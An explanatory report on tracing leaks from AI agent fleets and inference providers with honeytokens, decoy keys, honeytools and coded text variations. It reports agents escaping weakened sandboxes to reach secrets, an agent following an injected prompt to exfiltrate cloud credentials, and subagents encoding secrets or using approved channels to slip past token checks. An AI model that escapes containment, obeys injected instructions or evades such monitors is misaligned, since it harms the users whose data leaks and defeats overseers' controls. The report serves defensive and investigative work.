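Suppose the company has 10,000 marks in use, each eight characters long, and searches a trillion characters of random text for them. There are 62⁸, or about 2.18 × 10¹⁴, possible eight-character strings. At each position in the text, the chance of matching a particular mark is one in that number. The expected number of accidental matches is therefore

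10,000 × 10¹² / 62⁸ ≈ 46

Each chance match would point to an instance that had leaked nothing. With sixteen-character marks, the expected number of such matches is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, which is effectively zero. If capitals are lost, so that the marks and the text contain only lowercase letters and digits, the expected number for eight-character marks rises from 46 to about 3,500, but sixteen characters are still ample.

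Real text is not random, so these figures are only a guide. Strings like "k7Rq2ZpW" are common in code and web addresses but almost never appear in ordinary prose, so a search of news articles would produce far fewer than 46 matches. A mark made of ordinary words or a plausible date could turn up thousands of times, whatever its length. Matches also come in clusters, because a web page with an accidental match may have hundreds of copies. The company should search for each new mark before planting it and discard any that already appear somewhere.

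Sixteen random characters look natural in a key or a document reference, but not in the middle of a sentence. A mark in prose has to be made from choices between wordings. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 codewords, just enough for a thousand instances. Getting as many possible codes as sixteen random characters provide would take about 95 such choices, more than most documents have room for. The investigator therefore has to confirm by other means that a passage came from the company's file before reading a codeword from it.

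### Where to put it

Bait belongs in a place where an intruder would look but legitimate tasks never need to. In the four-instance office, the company could put a different decoy key in each instance's private settings folder, in a file that no task uses. An attempt to use A's key would point to A or to something else that could read A's folder. The shared memory would be a poor place for a decoy key, because B, C and D retrieve notes from it all day and would keep reading the bait.

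Search tools can also lead honest instances to decoys. If the fleet can search all the company's files, an honest instance that looks up "supplier prices" may receive the decoy price list along with the real one. Leaving decoys out of the search index prevents this, but also hides them from an intruder who relies on the search tool. Breadcrumbs can lead some of these intruders to the decoys, provided that honest instances have no reason to follow them.

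A false fact needs more care than a fake key, because it can do damage without anyone leaking it. If the company marks B's price file with a false price, B may quote it to a customer. A false bank account in a supplier's record could lead A to pay the wrong person. An instance may copy the fact into a note, and the others will then repeat it without any sign of its source. Before planting a false fact, the company should consider what would happen if every agent and every customer believed it. Very little would happen if they believed an invented project codename. The fact should not concern a real person or another business, since the trap works only if strangers end up reading it.

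The company also needs a private record of every mark, with its location, its recipient and the date. Without it, staff who found a mark on a web forum couldn't tell who had received it. No agent should have access to the record, because an agent that read it would know what to avoid. Staff should also test each kind of bait by setting it off once, to make sure the alert reaches someone who knows what it means. For an Amazon key, they should allow half an hour for the alert to arrive.

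## Watching for contact inside the fleet

An agent works in a loop. The model reads a prompt and writes a tool call, ordinary software runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model as part of the next prompt. An agent that picks up a fake key can be caught at three points: when the key enters the model's prompt, when the agent puts the key into a later tool call, and when someone tries the key at the service it appears to open.

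| Where to watch | What raises the alarm | What it records about the source | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service the key opens | Someone tries the key | Which key, the time and a network address | A thief who reads the key but never tries it |
| Outgoing tool calls | A call to a honeytool, or a call containing the key | Session, account, tool and contents of the call | A key that a command reads and sends in one step |
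| The prompt going back to the model | A tool result containing the key | Session, account and model | Encoded keys, images, and output that never returns to the model |

If an agent opens a file, reads the key and then uses it, the first sign appears in the prompt and the last at the service. An agent that does everything in one command can change this order. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step told the agent to read a file of Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts.

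### The same theft seen from three places

If the credentials file in that exercise had contained only a decoy key, the service that issued the key would have raised no alert until the thief decoded it and tried it. Encoding the key would not have prevented the alert, because the key has to be in its original form to work. The alert would have given the time and network address of the attempt, but it would not have identified an instance unless each one had its own key. An attempt from the company's own network would suggest that an instance tried the key itself, while an attempt from elsewhere would mean that the key had already left the network.

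A check on outgoing tool calls can act before any harm is done. Anthropic's Claude Code lets developers add such a check, which can allow a call, refuse it, postpone it or ask the user. In the exercise, the command would have named the credentials file and an outside address, but it would not have contained the key, because the computer reads the file only when the command runs. Searching the command for the key would therefore have found nothing, but a rule against sending that file anywhere would have worked.

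The third check covers everything sent to the model. *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic began offering business customers *inference hooks* in August 2026. Before the model starts on a request, Anthropic sends the conversation so far, including the results of tool calls, to a server that the customer runs, and waits for it to allow or deny the request. If an agent opens a file containing a honeytoken, the server can find the token before the model reads it, even if the agent has done nothing with it. In the phishing exercise, though, this check might have found nothing, because a command that sends a file away without displaying it leaves no copy of the key in the next prompt.

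Images also get past it. Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration* explains that the server receives text, with placeholders where images were, so it would miss a key in a screenshot. The server also doesn't receive the system prompt or the model's hidden reasoning.

### Which instance the record names

Each request that reaches the customer's server can carry the user's account, the application, the model and a session identifier. The account is useful when each employee runs one agent, but if a thousand instances share an account, only the session identifier can distinguish them. For Claude Code, the software on the user's machine supplies that identifier, which Anthropic calls "best-effort". A compromised machine could presumably supply a false one.

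In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, each session receives its own token with limited permissions. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's other access. Any service that requires the token can then distinguish sessions without relying on a name the agent chose.

The records can also have gaps. By default, the customer's server has five seconds to answer. If it doesn't, the customer's settings determine whether the request stops or goes ahead unchecked. Long conversations are a particular risk because they can reach about 10 megabytes, while one common type of web server rejects anything over 1 megabyte by default, and a rejection counts as a failure. A company that lets requests through after a failure may therefore skip the check for the instances that have worked longest and read the most. After repeated failures, Anthropic stops contacting the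 server until it recovers and records no individual requests in the meantime, so an investigator who overlooked this could mistake the gap for a period of little activity.

A company also has to decide whether to block a request or only record it. Blocking limits the damage, but the agent, and perhaps whoever is directing it, can tell from the error that the request was noticed. Inference hooks have a "shadow mode" that allows every request but still sends it to the customer's server. A company could use this to watch where a suspect instance goes next, as long as the instance can't reach anything valuable.

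### Anthropic's replay of sandbox escapes

Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (3 December 2026) reports a test of the prompt check. The honeytokens were outside the agents' *sandboxes*, isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. An agent that stays in its sandbox should never see one, so if a token appears in a request, the agent has probably got out.

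The method uses inference hooks. The customer gives its server a list of tokens, and the server denies any request that contains one. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes*, lists suggested hiding places for the tokens: folders that the sandbox does not share, the stored secrets of a server cluster, the names of servers where agents should never run, and network services outside the agent's task. Anthropic also released an open-source program that checks requests for the tokens and can search hundreds of megabytes per second on one processor core.

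Anthropic recommends random tokens that are at least eight characters long but short enough to stay intact when a tool cuts off long output. Eight characters is enough for a single token, but a fleet with a separate token for each instance needs longer ones to avoid accidental matches. An accidental match would stop an instance that had done nothing wrong, and every later request from that instance would also fail because the matching text would stay in the conversation.

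**The weakened sandboxes.** To produce escapes, the researchers used Siren, an evaluation introduced nine days earlier in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Siren gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something outside that would help it finish. It has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 sandbox environments. The weakness might be a wrong setting, a logic error or a publicly known flaw, and most scenarios also include a "tempter" that encourages the agent to look outside. Each sandbox ran inside a second, hardened virtual machine with no internet connection, so the agents could escape without reaching real systems.

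The researchers counted an escape whenever an agent set off a tripwire outside the inner sandbox. They then replayed the recorded sessions to see how often a honeytoken had appeared in the model's context. Of 1,753 sessions, 1,294 included an escape. The check would have blocked a request in 1,209 of those (93%) and missed the other 85. In 11 of the 1,209, the model had already seen the secret by the time of the blocked request, according to Pogorelec.

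These sessions probably don't represent how current models behave. Agents escaped in 74% of them, whereas O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, even in scenarios designed to tempt them. The 93% also depends on how well the tokens were placed along the routes out of these 26 environments. A company with a different layout could get a better or worse result from the same software.

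A live test would be stronger because it would show how an agent responds to being blocked. Nothing blocked the agents in the original sessions, so the replay can show only when the first block would have come. After that block, the agent might have given up or looked for another way to read the same file. A token also cannot undo the command that exposed it, so blocking the next prompt would be too late if that command had already sent the file to an outside server.

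Anthropic expects some agents to work around the block, particularly those that start *subagents*, other agents that each do part of a job. Suppose a parent agent starts a subagent to find a missing configuration file. The subagent leaves the sandbox and reads a honeytoken, and its next request fails. The parent sees only that the subagent failed. It might start another and tell it to encode whatever it finds. A search for the token's exact characters would then miss it.

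Anthropic's program counters this by including the token in the error message that the subagent returns. If the parent passes that message to its own model, the check finds the token in the parent's prompt and blocks that request too. Both agents then stop, even though only the subagent accessed the bait.

This helps with containment but makes the source harder to find. The investigator now has two blocked agents from one contact with the token. The earlier block should belong to the subagent that read the token. The parent may have given it an innocent task or may have sent it to that folder, and only the parent's instructions can show which. If software saved the error message in a shared memory, every instance that retrieved it would also stop, and an outsider who learned the token could stop them on purpose.

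The agents in Siren were doing routine work, and many left the sandbox because something outside would help them finish. A honeytoken that catches such an agent reveals overreach, which is worth knowing about but is different from leaking. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the agent, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. These measures should also make the remaining alarms easier to interpret, since fewer would come from agents that did not know where the boundary was.

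### AgentShield's traps in the tool list

AgentShield, introduced in May by Rassul and Rashid (2026), checks each outgoing tool call in three ways before the tool runs, looking for signs that a prompt injection has taken control of the agent.

- **Honeytools.** The agent's tool list includes three fakes: `export_all_user_data`, `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server` and `system_admin_console`. Each returns an error if the agent calls it.
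- **Honeytokens.** The agent's environment contains five fake credentials, including an administrator's password and a database login. AgentShield searches every tool call for them.
- **An allowlist.** This is a list of approved values for certain parts of a call, such as the accounts that may receive a bank transfer. AgentShield flags any other value.

The allowlist is an ordinary security rule and involves no deception. Someone has to write it separately for each workplace. Together, the three checks add less than 50 milliseconds to a call and need no second model.

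Rassul and Rashid tested the system in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, a messaging service, a travel agency and an office. They hid instructions, written in English, Kurdish, Arabic or a mixture of English and Kurdish, in the data the agents read. Each of four models faced 128 attacks in each of the four settings, or 512 runs per model.

| Model | Attack runs that raised an alarm | Honeytool alarms | Allowlist alarms |
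|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 8 | 106 |

Most runs raised no alarm because the model did not follow the hidden instruction. Rassul and Rashid therefore put more weight on the attacks that worked. AgentShield detected 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini, or 90.7%, and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. Too few attacks succeeded on the two open models to give a reliable figure.

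It is unclear what counts as a successful attack here. Rassul and Rashid report that none of 512 attacks on GPT-5-mini succeeded in a separate comparison without AgentShield. The 125 successes must therefore meet a looser definition, perhaps that the agent began to do what the attacker asked. If so, the perfect score means that AgentShield detected every agent that began to comply, which is still useful but is different from stopping 125 thefts.

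Little of this result came from bait. Across the four models, the allowlist raised 458 alarms and the honeytools raised 82, none of them on Llama 3.3. The honeytokens raised none in the standard tests, because the simulated agents never browsed the files containing the fake credentials, but they did catch attacks that specifically targeted credentials.

To check for false alarms, Rassul and Rashid ran AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks five times each on GPT-4o-mini, with no attacks. None of the 485 runs raised an alarm. They calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 0.79%, so a fleet that handles 5,000 tasks a day could see up to about 40 false alarms daily. Even this limit may be too low for another workplace, because repeating the same 97 tasks is weak evidence about other tasks. For example, a new supplier whose account is not yet on the allowlist would raise an alarm every time.

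**Attackers who know about the traps.** Rassul and Rashid also wrote 48 attacks to get around AgentShield, at three levels of attacker knowledge. At the first level, the attacker knows only that some defence exists. At the second, the attacker knows the names of the fake tools and might tell the agent to use ordinary email instead. At the third, the attacker knows how all three checks work and might tell the agent to hide information in the memo field of a payment, because the allowlist checks only account numbers. They planned to run each attack three times on each of four models in each of three languages, for a total of 1,728 runs.

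Of the two commercial models, GPT-5-mini refused every attack, and all 43 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini raised an alarm. With a sample this small, the true miss rate could still be about 7%. On the open models, 5 of 17 successful attacks on Llama 3.3 escaped detection, as did 2 of 24 on DeepSeek-V3.

All seven misses had mundane causes. Llama 3.3 sometimes put spaces in bank account numbers, which the check then did not recognise. DeepSeek-V3 put stolen credentials into a password-change field that the allowlist did not cover. Both gaps are easy to close once found, but a real workplace has far more tools and fields than the benchmark, and probably more such gaps.

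Agents in this test called the honeytools 87 times, even though some attacks warned that the tools were traps. Of these calls, 52 came from GPT-5-mini, on which no attack succeeded. Text that names a tool may be enough to make a model try it, even when the text says not to. If so, a honeytool alarm is good evidence that an instance has read hostile text, but weaker evidence that it has sent anything out. The first may be more useful to an investigator, because the hostile text is probably still in that instance's context.

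The four models, released between mid-2024 and August 2025, were small or already old by May 2026. Many of the attacks used a style of instruction that newer models usually refuse. Rassul and Rashid tried a second benchmark, but fewer than 1% of its attacks worked on current models, so there was nothing to detect. A stronger model might also avoid a tool whose name shows that it sends data to an attacker.

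AgentShield has a more basic limit, which Rassul and Rashid acknowledge. An agent that emails a secret to an approved contact, using the ordinary email tool, passes all three checks. Anthropic had a version of this problem in Claude Cowork, whose network filter approved connections to Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent use an attacker's key to upload the user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic changed the filter to pass only requests that carry the session's own token.

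### Traps for somebody else's agent

Rassul and Rashid contrast their system, AgentShield, with *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, which Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* protects a network from a hostile agent that has entered it. It places traps in the network, where an agent exploring it will come across them, and contact with a trap reveals that the agent is doing something malicious. AgentShield protects an agent from being hijacked, so its traps sit in the agent's own tool list. A company could use both, placing traps in its network and in its agents' tool lists.

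A network's owner usually does not control the agent that attacks it, so the owner can't read the agent's prompts or tool calls to trace it. A trap on a server can record the connection, any login the agent tried, and what it requested. If a thousand instances reach the network through one shared address, the owner can tell from the trap that one of them connected, but not which one. Hugging Face was in a similar position after the July attack, until OpenAI searched its own agents' files.

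A company could close much of this gap in its own fleet by giving each instance its own network address or credentials, or by planting a breadcrumb in each instance's workspace that leads to its own decoy server. A connection to the server mentioned only in instance 417's workspace would point to instance 417, or to something that had read its files.

### From an alarm to one instance

Neither Anthropic's study nor AgentShield's tested whether a defender could pick one bad instance out of a fleet. Anthropic counted how often a token appeared in sessions the researchers already had, and AgentShield's benchmark tested one agent at a time. Their catch rates therefore measure detection. Locating the source depends on what the company adds, mainly separate identities and separate tokens.

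The two additions check each other. Suppose the company with four instances gives each its own sandbox and hides a different token outside each one. The prompt check then blocks a request from C's session that contains B's token. If the company had used the same token for every instance, it would have blamed C and stopped there. The mismatch suggests that C got into B's part of the system, or that B's token reached C through the shared memory.

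The order of events can help distinguish these possibilities. If B had read its token in the ordinary way, the check would have blocked B's next request before B could write a note about it, so an earlier block in B's session would point to B. If there was no earlier block, C may have read the token directly, or B may have copied the file into the shared memory with a single command that never displayed its contents. The memory's log should show whether B wrote anything, and when.

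The blocked request can also point to the cause, because it contains the conversation up to that moment, including the emails and web pages the instance had read. Anthropic lists archiving such conversations among the common uses of inference hooks. An investigator with the archived copy can read back from the token to the text that led the instance to look for it, even if the instance finished its task and disappeared hours ago. An alert from the service behind a decoy key doesn't include this history, so the company would have to reconstruct it from whatever logs it kept.

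## Tracing a leak through outside services

An organisation can archive what its agents read and wrote, but it usually can't see what happens to a prompt that leaves its network. Many applications send their prompts to a router such as OpenRouter, which forwards each one to an *inference provider*, a company that runs the model. Some providers forward it again. Encryption protects the prompt between companies, but each company decrypts it on arrival and can read all of it, including any password or confidential file that an agent put there.

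In 2026 a team at the security company Dragos, led by HD Moore, who created the security-testing tool Metasploit, tested this chain with planted secrets. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports that the team used about two million prompts containing such secrets. They uncovered breaches at three providers and identified companies that ignored their customers' privacy settings.

### From a used key back to one prompt

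The team sent the prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake credentials, including keys to empty accounts in Amazon's cloud, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, adds that the team used each secret in only one prompt to one provider.

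Suppose Amazon's log shows that someone tried one of the keys at 09:40. The team looks up the key in its own records and finds the only prompt that contained it, along with the model, the router, the privacy setting and the time the prompt was sent. If the team sent the prompt at 07:15, someone copied the key between then and 09:40.

Whoever used the key almost certainly got it from that prompt or a copy of it, because an Amazon key includes a 40-character secret that nobody could guess. The keys could also have leaked from the team's own records, but that would probably have exposed keys sent to every provider, not just a few.

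Every company on a route sees the same secret, so the investigator has to compare routes to identify the company that leaked it. If keys sent to provider P through two different routers both leak, while keys that those routers sent to other providers stay unused, the source is probably P or something that only P's traffic passes through. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Ren and colleagues (2026) use unique tokens for a related purpose, to find out which web scrapers supply which language models.

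### Evidence from the three breaches

The earliest breach dates from mid-July. None of the three providers knew about the thefts until Moore's team told them. In some cases the attackers tried a stolen key within hours. They then looked for other credentials in the account and tried to create new users, which would have let them keep their access. They first used one key the day after the team planted it, on 22 October, and were still using it three weeks later.

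The providers were handling real customers' requests alongside the bait, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). This inference is reasonable because a thief copying traffic would have had little reason to take only the fake requests. However, the planted keys can't show which customers lost data.

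The largest breach involved about 200 Amazon keys, which Moore's team had sent to one provider in separate requests during a few short windows in late October. The attackers took every request in those windows. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that the thieves also got keys from requests that never reached a model, because the provider had turned them away first. A thief on the machine that runs the model would not normally have seen those requests, so Moore's team thinks the attacker was copying requests as they entered the provider's systems.

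The rejected requests are good evidence that the copying happened early, but they don't show how. An intruder who could read a log of all incoming requests would have obtained the same keys. The router also handled the requests before the provider rejected them, so the case against the provider is stronger if no one used the secrets that the same router sent elsewhere at the time. KBY Technologies notes that the front-door explanation is Dragos's interpretation, not a confirmed cause.

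The attackers missed no requests inside the windows, so they were probably copying everything during those periods. This holds even if the team drew the windows around the thefts afterwards. Suppose there were four windows with 200 requests in total. The first and last request in each window would count as stolen by definition, which leaves 192. If the attackers had been copying 95% of requests at random, the chance of getting all 192 would be 0.95¹⁹², or about 1 in 19,000.

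Someone used secrets from two of the providers together, almost immediately, from a single rented server. This is strong evidence that one person or group had both sets. It is weaker evidence that the same attacker broke into both providers, because two thieves could have supplied one buyer, or both providers could have used the same hidden intermediary. The short delay makes an ordinary sale less likely, but an automated feed between thieves could be just as fast. Dragos concludes only that one attacker appears to have compromised both.

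On 1 November the attacker also began using ARTEX, an AI tool for testing whether systems can be broken into, to check that the keys still worked. Some of the tool's requests to Amazon included its name. An investigator could search for that name elsewhere, but a match would not prove it was the same attacker, since others can run the tool or copy its name.

Twenty-four days after the team sent one prompt, somebody posted the prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and so concluded that whoever posted it was reading from a stored copy of the full prompt.

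Someone had almost certainly kept the full link, since even eight more random characters would be too many to guess. The evidence that they had kept the rest of the prompt is weaker, because the link could have come from a log that recorded only web addresses. The people in the chat may also have been investigating Dragos's complaint and found the link by searching their records for the eight characters. That would make the chat less suspicious, but the company would still have stored the link.

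### Leaks without a break-in

Under a *zero data retention* setting, a company promises not to routinely keep prompts and responses after it has handled a request. Some of the requests stolen in the two smaller breaches had this setting, which can't stop an intruder from copying a prompt as it arrives.

The setting also failed when no intruder was involved. Between July and October, the systems of a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, fetched the secret links from more than half the prompts that the team sent to its models. They fetched links from about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The same thing happened with prompts the team sent to American providers that resell the lab's models.

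A fetched link shows that software extracted and followed it, but not that a person read the prompt or that the lab kept the rest of it. On 24 November the Chinese AI company MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax turned this off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the addresses. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or responses had reached anyone outside the company. By this account, MiniMax had still stored part of some prompts marked for zero retention. Dragos has not confirmed whether MiniMax is the lab it described.

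The delay before a service fetches a secret link can reveal more than the fetch itself. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that one large American provider fetched such a link more than two months after the team's only request to its search service. A security scan of the incoming prompt would explain a fetch within seconds, but after two months somebody must have stored the link.

The evidence that people read prompts is stronger for an open marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller. Someone on a home internet connection in France took the passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on the team's test servers. Sellers received customers' prompts directly, so they could collect them with ordinary request logging, without breaking in.

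### Finding hidden intermediaries

A customer may never learn that a prompt reached such a marketplace. Moore's team found a router quietly forwarding some of its traffic to one. The router's operator later told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

The team built what Moore calls "something like traceroute for AI inference" to find hidden stops like this. Traceroute is a standard tool for listing the machines between two computers. It sends one message that expires after one step, another that expires after two, and so on. Each machine where a message expires normally replies, which reveals its address. Requests to AI models can't be set to expire after a given number of steps, so the team used two other signals.

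One was an **image link** in each request, which pointed to a server Dragos controlled. Any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and when it did so. If a prompt goes to an American provider and a computer at an unrelated company fetches the image, the prompt, or at least the link, has travelled further than the customer expected.

The other signal came from error messages, which the team triggered by sending slightly broken requests. Suppose a customer sends such a request to router R and expects it to go straight to provider P. P rejects it and returns an error. If an undisclosed company X sits between R and P, X wraps P's error in its own message before returning it to R. The customer then receives three nested messages instead of two, and the wording or format of the middle one may identify X.

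Both methods can miss a company. A system that only copies text never fetches the image, and a router that replaces every error with "request failed" hides the systems behind it. The results therefore show the minimum number of stops. The team traced about 2,000 routes and found systems it could not identify on several hundred of them. Some of these may be ordinary parts of a known provider's network, so the figure is not a count of leaks. Still, a customer who listed only the router and the named provider as suspects would often have an incomplete list.

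### OpenRouter's response and the unnamed companies

On 22 November, three days after Moore published the findings, OpenRouter removed three providers. It also withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 *endpoints*, each of which is one provider's service for a particular model. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that the researchers had flagged some of these endpoints and that OpenRouter included others as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of proven leaks. OpenRouter notified customers who might be affected and is adapting the researchers' method to run its own checks continuously. It is also looking for providers that forward requests to third parties. The tests showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

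Four companies have described their own part in public.

| Company | Its explanation | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Someone used an exposed access token to download stored samples of prompts | Three models, mainly on 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked its full security protections and could read requests during processing | One model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
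| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | Dates not given |
| MiniMax | Security monitoring stored web addresses from prompts and opened some of them | Some forwarded requests, including some marked for zero retention |

Together's case confirms from the provider's side that planted keys can reveal a real theft. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the stolen samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. Together had collected the samples for software testing and kept them in a private Hugging Face repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a token for that repository in public code. The used keys could lead an investigator back to Together, but someone who had only those keys might have looked for an intruder on the servers that ran the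 models. Finding the agent's mistake took the company's own investigation.

Dragos has not named the three breached providers, the marketplace or the Chinese lab. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed, and neither company has said whether the two groups are the same. Matching dates in the table are not enough to identify the providers, because others may have been breached at the same time and not disclosed it. For example, Phala's dates cover the windows in late October when attackers took every request, but the provider in that case may have been a different one.

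Customers can protect themselves without knowing the names. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, advised users of three of these models on its platform to treat every secret they had sent as exposed and to cancel any that had leaked.

### Keys stolen from a honeypot fleet

A smaller case from late summer shows how quickly thieves may use a key, and why the address they use it from can mislead. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), describes decoy servers that he runs with Glenn Thorpe. The two men put Amazon credentials in settings files where a thief scanning the internet would look. The credentials were genuine, but their permissions blocked almost everything a thief might try.

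On 29 August one decoy gave seventeen sets of credentials to a machine in Tokyo. Within ten seconds it began trying them on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, requesting the cheapest text model. Amazon refused all nineteen attempts. Machines using the same script returned over the following days. hrbrmstr counts 53 stolen credentials in the summary and 52 in the main text.

On 3 September a machine in Brussels tried another of the credentials, again ten seconds after the theft. The credential raised an alarm, although the machine had never appeared in the fleet's logs, whose last entry was from twenty minutes before the theft. The logs may have missed the machine's visit, or the credential may have reached it by some other route. A missing log entry seems more likely than a sale, because only ten seconds passed between theft and use.

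A second group used the stolen credentials from Amazon servers, whose addresses differed from those of the machines that stole them. It made 34 requests in one second, mostly to check how many emails and text messages the accounts could send. If the decoys' owners had blamed whoever owned the address in Amazon's alert, they would have found whoever used the key and perhaps missed the thief. For the same reason, finding keys from two providers on one server is weaker evidence that one attacker broke into both. hrbrmstr also couldn't tell whether the machines running the first script belonged to one person or to several people sharing tools.

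### Using the method with an organisation's own agents

A company can use Moore's method on its own agents if it puts a different secret in each test request and records the request's full route. With one secret per provider, an alarm would identify the provider but not the router, the privacy setting or the hour. A separate secret for each request lets the company work out all of these later and make comparisons it hadn't planned. If each copy can't have its own mark, coded combinations of fewer marks can still narrow the search.

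| Record for each secret | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Time sent | The earliest moment the theft could have happened |
| Instance, task and every tool or memory store that handled the secret | Whether the leak could have started inside the company |
| Router, provider and model requested | Which outside companies should have seen it |
| Any other systems found by tracing the route | Which outside companies also saw it |
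| Privacy setting | Whether the setting made any difference |

The company should choose the provider itself for these tests. If the router chooses, two requests that look identical in the company's records may go to different providers.

If a secret sent in an agent's request surfaces, the agent or one of its tools may have leaked it before the provider received it. To test its model provider, the company with four instances can send one secret in a request from instance A and another from a simple program that has no tools, memory or contact with the agents. Both requests use the same model, route and privacy setting. If both secrets surface, the provider or something else on the shared route is the likely source. If only A's secrets surface over many repeated pairs, the leak more likely came from A or the tools it uses.

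One pair is too few because a thief may take only some of the traffic. If the thief copies and uses a fraction *p* of requests at random, the chance that at least one of *n* test secrets raises an alarm is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a thief takes 1% of requests, 300 tests have a 95% chance of raising an alarm. At 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, and the company would need about 3,000 tests to reach 95%. If the thief tries only half the stolen keys, *p* falls by half, so the company needs about twice as many tests.

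Timing matters too, because the thefts in late October came in short windows. If the company sends all 300 tests on one morning, it will learn nothing about a theft that night. If it spreads the tests evenly over 30 days, one goes out every 144 minutes. A thief who copied everything for a single hour would have a 60 in 144 chance, or about 42%, of picking one up.

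## Narrowing the field with few marks or repeated tests

If a company gives each instance its own fake key, as Moore's team did with prompts, a single leaked key shows which instance received it. Other kinds of bait are harder to make in many distinct versions. A contract may have only a few places where the wording can vary, or the company may have only one or two false facts that anyone would believe. It can still find one leaker among a thousand by combining a few marks or by repeating a test.

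### Counting with two-way variations

Each place where a text can have either of two wordings doubles the number of possible copies, so ten places are enough for a thousand instances (2¹⁰ = 1,024). In general, *N* instances need log₂ *N* places, rounded up, where log₂ *N* is the number of times *N* must be halved to reach one. Thirteen places give only 8,192 copies, so ten thousand instances need fourteen, just four more than a thousand instances need.

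Elon Musk described a scheme of this kind in October 2022, when a Twitter user asked how Tesla had caught an employee who leaked confidential information in 2008. Musk replied that everyone had received what looked like the same email, but with one or two spaces between sentences, "forming a binary signature that identified the leaker", as NDTV reported. If one space stands for 0 and two spaces for 1, the gaps in each email form a binary number unique to one employee.

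Tesla reportedly had fewer than 400 employees at the time. The Intercept (2022) calculates that nine sentences would have given 512 different emails, but this counts the spacing after the last sentence, which software often trims. The eight gaps between nine sentences give only 256 versions, so Tesla would have needed ten sentences.

It is also unclear whether the spaces caught anyone. Ashlee Vance wrote in a 2015 biography that Musk retyped the leaked letter, printed it, and searched the printer logs for a document of the same size. Other reports mention fingerprints from a printout near a copier. The email that Tesla's general counsel spoiled by forwarding his own copy seems to have been a separate attempt, which varied wording such as "I am" and "I'm".

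Retyping an email removes its coded spaces, and web pages normally show two spaces as one. Punctuation can survive when software copies the text. The lyrics website Genius mixed straight and curly apostrophes to spell "red-handed" in Morse code, and later found the same pattern in Google's search results.

### Missing and altered variations

Each variation missing from the leaked text doubles the number of candidates. If the company codes its price file with ten variations and the leaked excerpt contains seven, about 2³ = 8 instances match it. If the excerpt contains only one, about 500 match.

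A code made of facts can survive some rewording. In *SemTrace*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took 12 pairs of true facts from each scientific paper in a set. In each PDF, they hid an instruction telling any model that reviewed the paper to mention one particular fact from each pair. A second model then checked which facts the review supported, and counted a pair as missing if the evidence was absent or unclear. On average, it could read about 10.8 of the 12 choices. After a neutral paraphrase, it could still read 9.1 to 9.5, and more than 98% of those matched the code.

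Zhang and colleagues asked only whether a review came from one particular marked copy, and they required at least eight readable choices. Their code could also distinguish recipients. It has 924 codewords, each with six 0s and six 1s, which is slightly too few for a thousand instances. If nine choices are readable and correct, at most three codewords fit.

An altered variation can be worse than a missing one, because it can point to the wrong instance. Suppose the company with four instances uses two variations, as in the second column of this table. If C's copy leaks and a spelling corrector changes the first variation, the leak reads 00, which is A's codeword.

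| Instance | Two variations | Each repeated three times | Five variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00 | 000000 | 00000 |
| B | 01 | 000111 | 01011 |
| C | 10 | 111000 | 10101 |
| D | 11 | 111111 | 11110 |

Repeating each variation three times and taking the majority corrects any single alteration, but needs six places. The codewords in the last column do the same with five, because any two of them differ in at least three places. If a leak reads 01001, it differs from B's codeword in one place and from every other codeword in at least two, so B is the best match. If two variations are missing and none is altered, the remaining three still fit only one instance. A set of codewords that differ enough to allow such corrections is an *error-correcting code*. For a thousand instances, repetition needs 30 places, while a standard design called a Hamming code needs 14.

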